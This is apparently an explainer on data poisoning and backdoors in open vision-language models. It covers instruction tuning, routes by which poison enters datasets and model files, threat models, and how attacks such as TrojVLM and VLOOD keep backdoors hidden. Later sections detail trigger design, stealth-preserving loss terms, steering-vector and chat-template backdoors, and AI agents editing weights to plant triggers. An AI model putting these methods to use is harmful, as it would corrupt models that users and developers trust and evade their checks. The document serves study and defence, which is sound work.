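# Data poisoning of open vision-language models through instruction tuning

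## What are open vision-language models, and what does instruction tuning do to them?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. An open model is one that anyone can, at minimum, download and run or train further, while other models run only on their owners' servers. The usual form of further training is instruction tuning, in which a developer collects examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired response, then adjusts the model until it tends to produce those responses. Building a good collection takes a lot of work, so developers often reuse one that someone else has published. In data poisoning, a person slips altered examples into such a collection, which can change what the finished model writes.

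### From an image to an answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, which researchers call features. A connector (papers also say projector, adaptor or merger) converts the features into a form that the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model LLaVA on this plan, with a connector so simple that it was a single matrix W:

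H = W · Z, where Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g is the encoder, Z holds the features and H holds the converted features. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and named the result LLaVA-1.5. The model is old for this field, but researchers still use its recipe and data as a common baseline, for example in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Several of the main poisoning experiments also use LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Its language model is Vicuna, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

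For example, a user might upload a photograph of a man ironing clothes while standing on the back of a moving car, which Liu and colleagues used to show what LLaVA-1.5 can do, and ask what colour the man's shirt is. The software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels, and CLIP divides it into 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. For each square, CLIP computes 1,024 numbers, which also reflect the rest of the picture because the encoder's layers mix information between squares. The connector then turns each list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096 to match the length of the lists that the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna uses to represent text.

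Vicuna reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 576 converted lists and the question's tokens form one sequence, and the language model processes them all in the same way. It computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one (always the most probable in the LLaVA-1.5 tests), appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the model produces a stop marker. If the question ends with a request for a single word or phrase, LLaVA-1.5 writes "Yellow".

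The language model receives only the 576 lists, not the pixels. This matters for poisoning because the language model can barely distinguish two pictures if the encoder gives them nearly the same features, even if they look quite different to a person.

The plan is still in use. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) presents an open model that also handles video, with a new encoder, a two-layer connector and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as its language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), has the same three parts. Its connector compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and additional connectors feed features from the encoder's middle layers into the first three layers of the language model. Some other designs have no separate encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the main network. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*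 (2026) compares them with the usual plan.

### What the model learns from an example

A training example consists of an image I, an instruction x and a response y. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues made 158,000 examples. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of existing photographs and the positions of the objects in them, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers without receiving the images. LLaVA-1.5 uses a mixture of about 665,000 examples, and LLaVA-OneVision-2 draws on two instruction collections of roughly 22 and 24 million. Collections of that size come mostly from merging older ones.

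Training needs a measure of how far the model is from producing the desired response. The standard measure, or loss, is the negative log-probability of the response given the image and the instruction. For a response of n tokens it is

L = −[log p(y₁ | I, x) + log p(y₂ | I, x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | I, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model currently gives to the next token of the desired response. If the response is the single token "yellow" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11. After each batch of examples the training program shifts the trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The image and the instruction enter only as conditions. The model does not have to predict them, and no term in the formula compares the response with the picture.

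So the model learns whatever pairing the data contain. If the response to the ironing photograph is "red", the loss falls as the probability of "red" rises, just as it would for the true answer. A response that the model gave a low probability produces a larger correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the desired token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope is −0.99 when p is 0.01 but only −0.1 when p is 0.9, so an example that agrees with what the model already predicts changes it very little.

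Not every wrong example has a lasting effect. Suppose the training data contain a hundred pictures that the model cannot tell apart, 99 with the response "yellow" and one with the response "red". The average loss is lowest when the model gives yellow a probability of 0.99 and red 0.01, so a user will almost always see "yellow". But if the picture paired with "red" carries a small mark that the others lack, the model can tell it apart. The loss is then lowest when the model answers "red" for pictures with the mark and "yellow" for those without it, however rare the mark is in the data. Real training may stop well short of this minimum, particularly when most of the weights cannot change, and only experiments can show how close it gets.

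The LLaVA-1.5 work shows harmless versions of both effects. Earlier models had trouble choosing between short and long answers. Liu and colleagues appended one fixed phrase, asking for a single word or phrase, to the training questions that had short answers. The tuned model then answered briefly when the phrase was present and could still write at length when it was absent. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger relies on the same kind of learning. Liu and colleagues also found that the model invented far fewer details in its descriptions when they raised the image resolution. They inferred that a model may tolerate a few errors in its training data but learns to make things up when too many responses mention details it cannot make out. Their explanation is tentative, but it fits the formula, because the loss rewards a response that mentions a detail whether or not the encoder has passed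 that detail on.

### Which parts change

Instruction tuning usually starts from a model whose parts have already been trained, and it often leaves some of them frozen, meaning unchanged during training. The LLaVA recipe has two stages. In the first, the developer trains only the connector and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 pairs of images and captions for this stage. The second stage is instruction tuning, which trains the connector and the language model together while the encoder stays frozen.

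The first stage, connector training, seems to do less than one might expect. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 10 to 20% of the caption pairs give most of the benefit. Averaging the weights of two connectors trained on different datasets produced one that did slightly better than either. But when two connectors had started from different random weights, averaging them reduced a captioning score from about 80 to 0.7. They interpret these results to mean that connector training performs a coarse alignment, which places image features in a region that the language model can use. If they are right, most of what a model learns to say about particular images must come from the pretraining of the encoder and the language model, or from instruction tuning.

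Other developers freeze less. Alibaba trained the Qwen3-VL connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on about a trillion in the next stage. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all of their model's parameters from the first stage, with separate learning rates for the three parts. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), a version of Qwen3-VL-8B whose encoder stayed frozen averaged 68.6% on six benchmarks, against 68.2% for a version whose encoder was trained in two of the three stages. Freezing also saves memory and computing time, so people adapting a finished model on a small budget have good reason to do it.

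They can save more with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

W₀x + BAx

and training changes only A and B (x here is the layer's input, not the instruction). If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, the two thin matrices together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, the inventors reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than in full training. The method is still in everyday use. *Read Before You Use* (2026) describes tuning Qwen3-VL with adapters of rank 16 on the language model while the encoder and the connector stay frozen.

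LoRA limits how many parameters are trained, but the examples still train the model toward the same outputs because the loss is the same. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W₀, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, which produces a matrix of the same size as W₀. Anyone who downloads the merged model has no separate adapter to inspect.

### Poisoning, backdoors and how to count them

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training examples. Its two broad kinds are trigger-free poisoning and backdoors. In trigger-free poisoning, the changed behaviour appears on ordinary, unaltered inputs. For example, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, made LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs of junk food as healthy, and any user with a picture of a hamburger could receive such an answer. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the image or text contains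 a particular pattern, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, so the usual quality tests do little to reveal the backdoor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, count backdoors as a form of data poisoning, but a person who controls the training can also build one in directly.

Researchers describe most experiments with two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a developer tunes a model on 20,000 examples, and an attacker wrote 200 of them, all teaching the model to refuse to answer when a trigger is present. The poisoning rate is 1%. A tester adds the trigger to 500 new images and gets 470 refusals, for an attack success rate of 94%. The same 500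 images without the trigger produce 5 refusals, or 1%. The tester needs this second result because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 100%.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that covers 12 attack methods, shows why the comparison matters. It gives success rates with and without the trigger at a poisoning rate of about 1%. With a trigger in the text, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 refused every triggered request and no others. At the same poisoning rate, one of the image triggers had no effect on refusals. When the goal was instead to make the model follow harmful instructions, the poisoned model complied with 32.3% of requests with that image trigger, but the untouched LLaVA-1.5 already complied with 35.6% of those requests, so the attack achieved nothing.

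The poisoning rate can also mislead, because it depends on how much clean data surrounds the poison. Xu and colleagues' attack worked with as few as 50 poisoned examples alongside 3,500 clean ones, a rate of 1.4%. The same 50 examples would make up less than 0.01% of the 665,000 in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, and the experiment does not show that the attack would still work in that mixture.

### Four meanings of "open"

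Developers call very different releases open. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, 2024) proposes three classes based on how much of the code, data and documentation a developer publishes. It lists 17 components, from the weights to the model card, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites it in support of treating openness as a spectrum. All 17 components are things the developer releases, but for data poisoning, what goes into the training data matters at least as much. Four questions therefore need separate answers: whether outsiders can contribute training data, and whether the data, the weights and the training recipe are each public.

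| | Molmo2 | LLaVA-OneVision-2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders contribute data? | Indirectly, through web videos and dozens of existing datasets; the team's own annotators wrote much of the rest | Indirectly; most of its image instructions come from collections that others published | Indirectly, through web pages and documents |
| Are the data public? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the weights public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
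| Is the recipe public? | Yes, with code | Yes, with code | In part; a report gives the stages and the amounts of data |

None of the three takes examples directly from strangers. Outside contributions arrive through other people's datasets and the web. For instance, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) explains that the set of 22 million instruction examples LLaVA-OneVision-2 inherited combines many earlier datasets.

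Many releases fall between these cases. Microsoft published the weights and fine-tuning code of one model with the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026), but promised only part of the training data. At the most open end, the Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released its data, its code and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. An outsider who finds an odd behaviour can therefore look for the stage at which it first appeared.

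Clark and colleagues class Qwen3-VL as "open weights only", and nobody outside Alibaba can search its training data for poison. Yet the data include web pages and three million PDF files from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so people outside Alibaba wrote part of what the model learned from. Closed training data can therefore still contain material from outsiders. Whether openness on the other scales adds to the danger is a separate question.

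## How can poisoned data reach an open model?

Several people usually handle an instruction example before anyone trains a model on it. Someone posts a picture on a website. A research group copies the picture, or just its address, into a dataset, and a person or a model writes a question and answer to go with it. Someone else merges that dataset with many others. A developer downloads the merged collection, trains a model on it and publishes the model, which other people train further. An outsider can interfere at each of these steps, and people at later steps mostly trust the earlier work.

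FineVision is a public collection of instruction data that Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) built from more than 200 public datasets. After cleaning, it had 185 subsets with 24.3 million examples in total. The developers of LLaVA-OneVision-2 then trained on FineVision, so an altered answer in one of the original datasets could have passed through both teams' work and into a finished model.

### Images that exist only as links

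Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user of such a dataset has to download the pictures again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the content at these addresses can change after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and choose which pictures later users download from it. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users receive different pictures from the same address.

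Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Old datasets were the easiest targets, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered each request with an error message instead of a picture.

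Someone who buys domains cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, but can look for addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They then trained a CLIP model, the type of network that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its vision encoder. In 60% of trials, the model put a chosen picture into the category the attacker wanted. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time. Replaced images can therefore corrupt a vision encoder before instruction tuning begins, but the experiment did not test what a vision-language model built on that encoder would write.

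Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers, and six of the datasets now come with a hash for each image, a short code that stops matching if the file changes. They also added an option to check these hashes to the program that most people use to download the datasets. However, three large datasets released after the first version of their paper (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELICS) still had no hashes when they revised it. The check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize and recompress their images. Of the 2.9 million pictures from the 2018 dataset CC3M that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

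Wiedmann and colleagues worked on the image files themselves, dropping broken ones and shrinking large ones, so changing a website today does not affect people who download FineVision. But if someone had replaced a picture before the team or one of its suppliers fetched it, the replacement would now be in everyone's copy. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar problem with Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, although they expected blocks and rate limits to keep the real figure lower.

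### Examples that strangers contribute

An outsider who can write whole examples doesn't need to look for suitable captions. Wiedmann and colleagues collected datasets from wherever their creators had put them, including Hugging Face (a website where anyone can publish models and datasets), GitHub, project websites and personal cloud storage. A few entries in their bibliography credit a dataset only to a username. Whoever merges those datasets may therefore know almost nothing about who wrote the examples, although a username alone doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the data.

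Robotics depends on contributors even more, since someone has to record each example with a physical robot. LeRobot is an open-source robotics platform whose users share their recordings. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested what a malicious contributor could do there. They targeted smolVLA, a small open model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements instead of text. They recorded 400 episodes of the arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square, and used 320 of them for training. Then they added poisoned episodes that paired an instruction containing a trigger word with commands to hold one fixed pose.

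Three poisoned episodes, a poisoning rate of 0.9%, were enough to make the robot fail all 90 attempts when the instruction contained the trigger word. Without the trigger word, the robot succeeded about half the time, the same as a robot whose model was trained only on clean data. With a single poisoned episode, the robot succeeded in 6.7% of attempts with the trigger word. The word also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the beginning.

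The trigger word itself may explain part of this drop, since the unpoisoned model succeeded in only 27.8% of attempts when the word was present. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as it should and just missed the target, so the fall from 27.8% to 6.7% is the better measure of the poison's effect. The result with three episodes is harder to attribute to the trigger word alone, because the model's commands moved toward the fixed pose that the researchers had trained it to produce.

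Bühler and Schutera made and poisoned these recordings themselves and do not report any poisoned data on LeRobot. The platform's community collection had 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes, so an attacker who needed the same rate of about 1% would have to add roughly 230 episodes. That would take little work, since the method reuses existing recordings. But the researchers tested only one task, one robot and one trigger word, and did not establish whether the attack would work at that scale.

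### Answers that another model wrote

Models wrote most of the answers in many newer collections. Wiedmann and colleagues list several examples. ShareGPT4V began with 100,000 image descriptions from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and grew to 1.2 million with the help of a captioning model. Docmatix has about 9.5 million questions and answers on 2.4 million document images, and its makers filtered out around 15% of the generated pairs because the answers were invented or the questions had no answer. A few deliberate errors would be hard to notice among so many ordinary ones in the raw output.

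Machine-written captions also let an outsider alter a dataset's text without access to the dataset. For example, an attacker can publish a photograph of a hamburger with its pixels changed slightly, so that a captioning model's encoder gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of a salad. A person still sees a hamburger, but the model describes a salad, and the dataset's makers store the picture with that caption. This is called adversarial mislabeling. It removes the main limit on a buyer of expired domains, who controls pictures but not captions. If a developer downloads the pictures and has a model write new captions, the buyer can influence the captions too.

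The attacker has to design the pixel changes to fool the model that writes the captions, or a model similar enough that the same changes work on both. The changes also have to survive any resizing and compression. The finished image-caption pair looks wrong to anyone who checks it, so this method works best where nobody does. Research on adversarial mislabeling in 2025 targeted image generators, whose developers also train on machine-written captions, so its results do not carry over directly to instruction tuning.

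Some developers use open captioning models to write their training data, and a poisoned model could pass on its behaviour through the answers it writes. Bühler and Schutera cite earlier work, VIA, which showed that poisoned content can spread through synthetic data in this way. A backdoor would probably spread less easily than trigger-free poisoning, because the captioning model writes normal answers unless the pictures or prompts it receives happen to contain the trigger.

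### Merged collections

A team can catch poison when it merges datasets, and Wiedmann and colleagues checked their data more carefully than many teams. Claude, working as an agent, wrote the programs that converted each dataset to a common format. A person reviewed every program and looked at a random sample of its output. Automatic steps removed unreadable images, stray characters and empty answers. Two Qwen models then scored every turn from 1 to 5 on four qualities: formatting, relevance, how much the question depends on the image, and how well the question matches the image.

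The team designed these checks to find sloppy data. None of the four scores measures whether the answer matches the picture. The model that scored relevance was given only the text, so it could give a high score to the answer "red" for a question about a shirt's colour, whatever colour the shirt is. The team does list image-text alignment among its cleaning checks, which might catch crude mismatches. It also found that keeping a broad range of data gave better models than strict filtering, so it published the scores and let users decide whether to remove low-scoring turns.

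Random samples are of limited help when the poison is rare. Suppose an attacker altered 50 examples in a subset of 131,000 and a reviewer looked at 500 examples chosen at random. The chance that the reviewer would see even one altered example is

1 − (1 − 50/131,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The reviewer would then still have to recognise it as malicious and not just as a mistake.

Merging also dilutes the poison. Those 50 examples would be 0.04% of the subset but only 0.0002% of FineVision. But developers do not always train on a whole collection. Wiedmann and colleagues themselves tuned several small models on a single subset of tasks that involve operating a computer screen, and anyone who does this gets any poison in that subset undiluted.

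Datasets also circulate in several versions. The FineVision team found three common variants of one set of science diagrams online and merged them. A slightly altered copy of a popular dataset may therefore attract little attention when someone uploads it, and teams that later reuse the data may not check it again. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* reuses its predecessor's instruction data unchanged and refers readers to the earlier release for details of the sources.

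### Reused checkpoints and parts

Training of LLaVA-OneVision-2 began from a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Most instruction tuning starts from an existing model, so a developer who uses only clean data can still inherit a backdoor. Smaller components can also carry one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish a poisoned adapter, such as one made with LoRA, and wait for others to download it and merge it into their models. An attacker could distribute a poisoned connector in the same way.

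In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and promotes secure coding at the company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, presented her poisoning of this text model as a warning to people who rely on code written by AI. The price covers only the first part of a real attack, because other people still have to choose the poisoned model over the many others on offer.

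In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label meaning that someone has altered the weights so the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. A user who compares the weights of one of these models with the original's will always find changes, and cannot easily tell whether they include a backdoor.

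Microsoft's security researchers published two posts in November 2026 about agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how an attacker can give an agent a backdoor without poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten neurons (single computing units of the network). The researchers also found that the strongest current AI agents can spot such edits.

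The same kind of editing works on vision-language models. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook used two Claude models to plant backdoors in five small open vision-language models. The Claude models examined the weights, chose which ones to change and helped design image triggers that people cannot see. They changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and each backdoor cost less than $30. Attack success rates reached 100% in the best case. Li and colleagues retested some older editing methods and found that attacks that had worked on earlier text models had less effect on modern ones.

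An attacker who can get people to download a whole model has options other than poisoning training data, and some may be easier. Poisoned data is more useful to an attacker who wants to tamper with a model that a trusted developer will train and publish.

### Tampering with everything except the data and the weights

A downloaded model includes its weights, code that defines the computation, and a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. People who run models on their own computers often download all of this as a single GGUF file. Volunteers make many of these files from the original developer's release, which gives an outsider another chance to tamper with the model.

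*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that changes only a model's chat template, leaving the weights and training data as they were. The altered template inserts hidden instructions when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. Across eighteen text models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the altered files. To a user, this looks just like a backdoor from poisoned data, but replacing the template with a clean one removes it.

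Criminals already use this method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which the security project Malspark ran on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the model files contained a Windows program for remotely controlling a computer. It was at the end of the file, after the weights, and the software that runs models never reads that part. The templates in these two models contained instructions for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program. The templates in the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

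ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that loading the files did no harm by itself. A user had to run the command or give an agent permission to run programs. All five repositories were offline by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one file still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads.

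Neither attack needed poisoned training data, though news reports may call such models "poisoned". Malspark's scan is also weak evidence of how common data poisoning is. It checked for suspicious templates and for extra bytes after the weights, and a model that had learned a backdoor in training could have neither.

Another place to hide a backdoor is the code that defines the model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a small calculation to one layer of several models, including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. If h is the list of numbers that the layer normally passes on, the altered layer passes on

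h + T(x) · s

where T(x) is 1 if the input text x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model computes exactly what it did before, so no test on ordinary inputs can reveal the change. With the trigger, the fixed list of numbers s pushes the model toward the behaviour the attacker wants.

To find s, the researchers ran two small sets of prompts through the model, one with the desired behaviour or topic and one without. They averaged the layer's output for each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result. They paired every prompt with the same neutral image, because a direction computed from text alone might partly reflect the lack of an image. The attack involves no training, and retraining the weights on clean examples would not remove the added code.

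The table sets these attacks beside data poisoning.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Does the victim have to train a model? | Do the model's learned weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Altered checkpoint or adapter | The weights of a finished model or part | No | Yes |
| Tampered architecture | The code that defines the computation | No | Not necessarily |
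| Altered chat template | The program that prepares the model's input | No | No |
| Malware | A program inside the model file or next to it | No | No |

### Has anyone poisoned a real dataset?

None of these studies and security reports documents a real attack on a public visual instruction dataset. Researchers made the poisoned examples in these sources for their own experiments.

In the most thorough search, Carlini and colleagues looked for web domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no sign of an attack. The LAION-400M search was difficult because about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022, nearly always for ordinary reasons. The researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the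 domains involved.

A search like this would miss most of the other ways poisoned data can reach a model. For example, if a contributor uploads wrong answers with genuine pictures, no domain changes hands and no image changes. Well-made poisoned data is also meant to look normal, and people who find a strange answer in a dataset will usually assume it is a mistake. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Bühler and Schutera mention one possible case outside the laboratory, in which text someone had spread across the internet seemed to weaken the safety training of the chatbot Grok. Their source is a post on X, and the case does not involve images.

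Known attackers on Hugging Face have used methods that work faster than poisoning a dataset. The program hidden in the two Malspark files steals browser passwords and mines cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in the same month the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that steal login details. A poisoned instruction dataset takes effect much later, if at all, because a developer must first train on it and people must then use the resulting model. It would suit a patient attacker who wants to change what a widely used model says about a product, a person or a political question.

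## What do researchers assume the attacker knows and controls?

An outsider who slips a few examples into a public dataset has far less power than someone who trains a whole model and publishes it. Papers about both kinds of attacker report success rates close to 100%, and those rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers allowed the attacker to do. Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model. For poisoned vision-language models, it has to answer five questions:

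1. Can the attacker change only the training data, or also the training itself?
2. What does the attacker know about the model?
3. What does the attacker know about the victim's data, and about the people who will later use the model?
4. Do the poisoned examples have to get past a person who checks them?
5. What does the attacker want the model to do?

Assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls differ widely across six published attacks. In Shadowcast, Xu and colleagues added normal-looking examples that changed a model's answers about ordinary pictures. The other five attacks plant backdoors. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) altered a few instruction examples. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, an overlapping team (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) built a whole instruction set that included some poisoned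 examples and called the attack MABA.

In the remaining three papers, the attacker does the training. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) retrained a model on data they fully controlled. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did the same without the model's original data, using a method they named VLOOD. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained only the vision encoder, in an attack called BadVision.

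| Attack | What the attacker changes | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of data and users | Must the examples look normal? | Goal | A real route to this access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | Adds examples | The vision encoder, or only a surrogate model | Has pictures of both concepts | Yes | Describe one concept as another, without a trigger | Contribute to a dataset, or post captioned pictures that others collect |
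| VL-Trojan | Alters a few examples | The vision encoder | Can edit part of the victim's instruction data | No, but there must be few of them | Give a chosen response when a trigger appears | Write examples as a contractor, or run a service that generates them |
| MABA | Supplies an instruction set | Has the pretrained model | Has neither the original data nor the users' inputs | No | Give a chosen response when a trigger appears | Publish an instruction dataset |
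| TrojVLM | Data and training | Everything | Has all the training data | No | Insert chosen text into an otherwise accurate answer | Tune an open model and publish the result |
| VLOOD | Data and training | Everything | Lacks the original data; uses public pairs of images and text | No | Insert chosen text into an otherwise accurate answer | Download a finished model, retrain it and upload it again |
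| BadVision | The encoder's training | The encoder, but not the model built on it | Has a set of images, which need not resemble the encoder's training data | No | Make any triggered picture pass for one target picture | Republish an altered encoder, or a model that contains it |

Some of these papers name a route themselves. The VL-Trojan paper names outsourced data and examples generated through commercial services, Xu and colleagues name crowdsourcing and web crawling, and Liu and Zhang name republished encoders. The other routes in the table are inferred from the access each attack needs.

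### Changing the data or running the training

*BackdoorVLM* distinguishes data-level attackers, who can only add or alter training examples, from training-level attackers, who control the training and hand on the finished model. It classes Shadowcast, VL-Trojan and MABA as data-level attacks, and TrojVLM, VLOOD and BadVision as training-level ones. The difference shows in the loss. For a dataset with some poison in it, the total is

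total loss = Σ L(clean example) + w · Σ L′(poisoned example)

where L and L′ are the losses for the two groups and w is a weight. A data-level attacker has to accept w = 1 and L′ = L, because the developer's program treats all examples alike. A training-level attacker can choose both.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned. Together they carry 1% of the total weight in the sum when w = 1, and half of it when w = 99. A data-level attacker could get the same balance only by submitting 9,900 poisoned examples, which would raise the poisoning rate to 50% and make the poison much easier to notice.

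Training-level attackers also decide which parts of the model to train and for how long. They can test the model before publishing it and retrain it if the backdoor does not work. An attacker who only contributes examples usually gets one attempt and may never learn whether a developer used them.

### How TrojVLM and VLOOD keep normal answers intact

For TrojVLM, Lyu and colleagues wanted a model that correctly describes a picture containing the trigger but also includes a phrase chosen by the attacker in the description. They started from BLIP-2, an older open model that they had already tuned on clean captions or questions, and trained only its connector. When they used the ordinary loss, the phrase's random positions in the poisoned captions disturbed the usual links between words, and the model sometimes repeated the phrase or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

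So they added a second term to the loss. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The new term is smaller when the model's predicted embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of the correct token, so a word close in meaning to the correct one adds less to the loss than an unrelated word.

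With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the phrase appeared in 97.6 to 99.7% of the captions for triggered pictures, depending on the dataset and the phrase. The extra term contributed little to this success rate, which fell by at most 1.5 percentage points when the researchers removed the term. Removing it reduced caption quality somewhat more. The score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones, fell by 2.3 to 5.9 points from about 115.

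VLOOD deals with an attacker who has downloaded a finished model but not its training data. Lyu and colleagues used 3,000 clean image-text pairs from a different dataset, plus a poisoned copy of each. Training on these with the ordinary loss produced an obvious backdoor, because the attacker's chosen phrase also appeared in the captions for 62.7% of clean images. The researchers then made three changes.

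The first keeps a copy of the original model and penalises the new one whenever the two give different next-token probabilities for a clean picture. The second pulls the embeddings that the model predicts for triggered pictures toward those of the intended caption. The third adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training, giving more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worse. The researchers tested each change alone and then all three together:

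| Training loss | Phrase appears on clean pictures | Phrase appears on triggered pictures | Caption quality on clean pictures (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With comparison to the original model | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| With embedding term | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| With shifting weight | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| All three | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

The comparison with the original model preserved normal behaviour so well that it removed the backdoor. The shifting weight alone fixed the leak but somewhat reduced caption quality, which the full combination restored.

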